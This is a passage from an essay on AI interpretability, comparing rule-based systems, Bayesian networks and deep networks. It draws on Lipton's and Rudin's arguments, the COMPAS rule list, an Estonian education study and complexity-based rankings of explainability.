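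Decomposability can also mislead. Lipton gives the example of a weighted sum that predicts flu, in which the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on the other inputs. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people:

| | Vaccinated | Flu rate if vaccinated | Flu rate if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 800 | 12% | 20% |
| Younger people | 200 | 2% | 3% |
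| Everyone | 1,000 | 10% | 6.4% |

A model that includes age gives vaccination a negative weight, because vaccinated people in each age group get less flu. A model without age gives it a positive weight, because most vaccinated people are old and old people get more flu. Both weights are easy to read, but someone who sees only the second model might conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, do well on algorithmic transparency. Researchers can prove that training reaches a unique solution, but they have no similar guarantee for deep networks. But to match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs so heavily transformed that they no longer mean much to a person. A deep network can usually work from nearly raw data, so its inputs are easier to understand. Choosing between them often means giving up one kind of transparency for another.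 Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which definition they mean.

Many comparisons also change the task along with the design. One commenter complained that Wentworth had compared a small causal diagram, which doesn't do anything by itself, with a neural network that recognises trees. A fair comparison would need an older program that also recognised trees. The usual ranking has the same problem when people picture a one-page rule list at one end and a large language model at the other.

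### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past offences. DARPA's chart suggests that accuracy falls as interpretability rises, but she calls this trade-off a myth. A single scale would be more useful if the trade-off always held.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS produced a rule list that is equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

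- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge can also see at a glance that the rule list leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

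Readable models can lead to better accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again. This process produced the most accurate models, which were simple.

Later studies of tabular data partly support her view. In *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining* (2025), Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues used test results and questionnaires from 453 Estonian pupils in third grade to predict their mathematics scores in seventh grade. Methods of both kinds did well when the dataset had similar numbers of high and low performers, but struggled to identify low performers when these were a minority. However, the paper cites several earlier education studies in which methods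 such as neural networks beat decision trees. Baugh and colleagues found that converting a neural network into rules can also reduce accuracy.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that engineers can build some kinds of interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Some researchers make language models easier to read by training them with most of their connections removed. In an online discussion, one commenter estimated that useful levels of this sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. Someone who had worked on the method called the estimate pessimistic, because the team had hardly tried to optimize it, but doubted that the method would ever be as efficient as ordinary training.

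Rudin's advice to try a readable model first is sensible for a clinic that works from a table of findings. It is much less useful to someone choosing a chatbot, since no rule list or Bayesian network can do a chatbot's job.

### Systems that fit more than one category

A ranking of three kinds of system also requires that people can tell them apart. Researchers often divide AI methods into symbolic ones, which use explicit symbols and rules, and sub-symbolic ones, which work with numbers. Hooshyar and colleagues point out that the boundary depends on what the classification is for:

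| Method | Grouped by how easy it is to explain | Grouped by how it represents knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and decision trees | symbolic | symbolic |
| Bayesian networks | symbolic | sub-symbolic |
| Logistic regression | symbolic | sub-symbolic |
| Random forests | sub-symbolic | symbolic |
| Neural networks | sub-symbolic | sub-symbolic |

They add that Bayesian networks and random forests could also count as hybrids. Researchers who use the middle column should expect to find symbolic methods easier to explain, because they have defined symbolic methods as the ones that are easier to explain.

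The three kinds of model aren't sharply separated mathematically either. The clinic's two-unit neural network is technically a Bayesian network in which every probability is 0 or 1. For example, a smoker who is short of breath has A = 2 with probability 1. The neural network can also be rewritten as a decision tree. Every patient gets the same decision from each version, but the model's size and layout change.

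Some engineers combine the designs deliberately. Hooshyar and colleagues tested a knowledge-based neural network, which starts from rules that people have written. In simplified form, the clinic could build one like this:

1. One unit represents "smokes or is short of breath". It gives each sign a weight of 1 and switches on if the total is at least 1.
2. Another unit adds the X-ray to that result, and recommends referral if the total is 2.
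3. Training on patient records then adjusts the weights.
4. A program extracts a new set of rules from the trained network.

In the Estonian study, this hybrid was better than the other methods at identifying both groups of pupils when one group was much smaller, because the written rules made up for the shortage of examples. But training can change what a unit means. If training lowers the weight for shortness of breath to 0.4, the first unit no longer switches on for a breathless non-smoker. An engineer who still calls it "smokes or is short of breath" makes the mistake McDermott warned about. The extracted rules could reveal the change if they match the trained network.

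Other hybrids have an understandable overall structure but opaque parts. In *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, a discussion among users of the statistical software Stan, a contributor describes Bayesian models in which a neural network replaces one of the formulas. One such model estimates the masses of galaxies. A reader can understand what the neural network is for and how researchers trained it without knowing how it calculates its answer. The contributor says even an ordinary Bayesian model can be "utterly opaque" if its author doesn't try to make it understandable.

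### Comparing the systems by task

It is more informative to list what someone might want from a system and say when each design can provide it:

| What someone wants | Rule-based system | Bayesian network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one decision | Yes, if the program records the rules it ran. | Yes, if the network is small. In a large one, most readers need a summary. | Only in very small networks. A model's written reasoning is not a record of its computation. |
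| Understand the whole model | Yes, if there are few rules and they don't interfere with one another. | Yes, if there are few variables and the reader understands probability. | Not yet, for any large network. |
| Know what each part stands for | Yes, if the conditions match recorded facts and someone has checked them. | The same, but unobserved variables need separate tests. | Only by experiment. Many neurons now have useful descriptions, but concepts may be spread over several. |
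| Understand how it was made | Yes, if the authors recorded their reasons, or the learning method comes with a guarantee. | Yes, if experts can justify the graph and the source of each number. | The training procedure is known, but not fully why it works. |
| Predict what an action would do | Only if the rules describe causes. | Only if the arrows are causes and the effect is identifiable. | Only with causal assumptions or evidence from interventions. Language models can sometimes reason from these, but not reliably. |
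| Find a short, guaranteed reason for a decision | Often quick for trees, but can be very slow for overlapping rules. The shortest reason can be hard to find in both. | Quick for naive Bayes. Other networks may need compiling first. | Can be very slow, even for moderate sizes. |
| Work directly from images or ordinary text | Poorly, unless another system extracts the facts. | Poorly, for the same reason. | Yes. This is where deep networks have the clearest advantage. |

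To turn the table into one score, someone would have to decide how much each row matters. A doctor choosing a treatment might give most weight to the effects of actions, while a tribunal reviewing a benefit decision might care more about tracing how that decision was reached.

### The case for a common standard

People choosing between systems, such as a hospital comparing two products, need a more useful answer than "it depends". A common standard can work if it sets the questions in advance.

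The complexity results of Barceló and colleagues offer one such standard. Suppose one design ranks above another only if it is never harder for a computer to explain and is sometimes easier. On the four questions compared earlier, decision trees and threshold units rank above deep networks. Neither trees nor threshold units rank above the other, because each is easier to explain on one question. Decision sets rank alongside deep networks.

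This gives a partial order rather than a single scale. It partly supports the usual ranking, since some simple designs rank above deep networks. But it puts some rule-based systems at the top and others at the bottom, and it can't replace the user studies.

Researchers could also compare systems on a matched task, as in the proposed experiment with ten findings. They could then say that one model is easier to understand for that task, without claiming the same of its whole family. This is enough to apply Rudin's advice, since a hospital only needs to know whether a readable model does the hospital's task as well as the opaque one.

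In the Estonian study, Hooshyar and colleagues trained decision trees, rules, a Bayesian network, a deep network and a hybrid on data from the same pupils, and the methods relied on different factors. The symbolic group, which here included random forests, depended mainly on cognitive skills and motivation, while the sub-symbolic group gave more weight to earlier learning and gender. A school could therefore get different explanations of why a pupil was at risk, depending on which model it used.

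But the explanations were not fully comparable. The researchers explained the deep network with SHAP, an external method, whereas they took the other models' explanations from the models themselves. They also valued explanations that fitted theories of learning. A teacher might find such an explanation more convincing, but it could still misdescribe the model or be of no use in helping a pupil.
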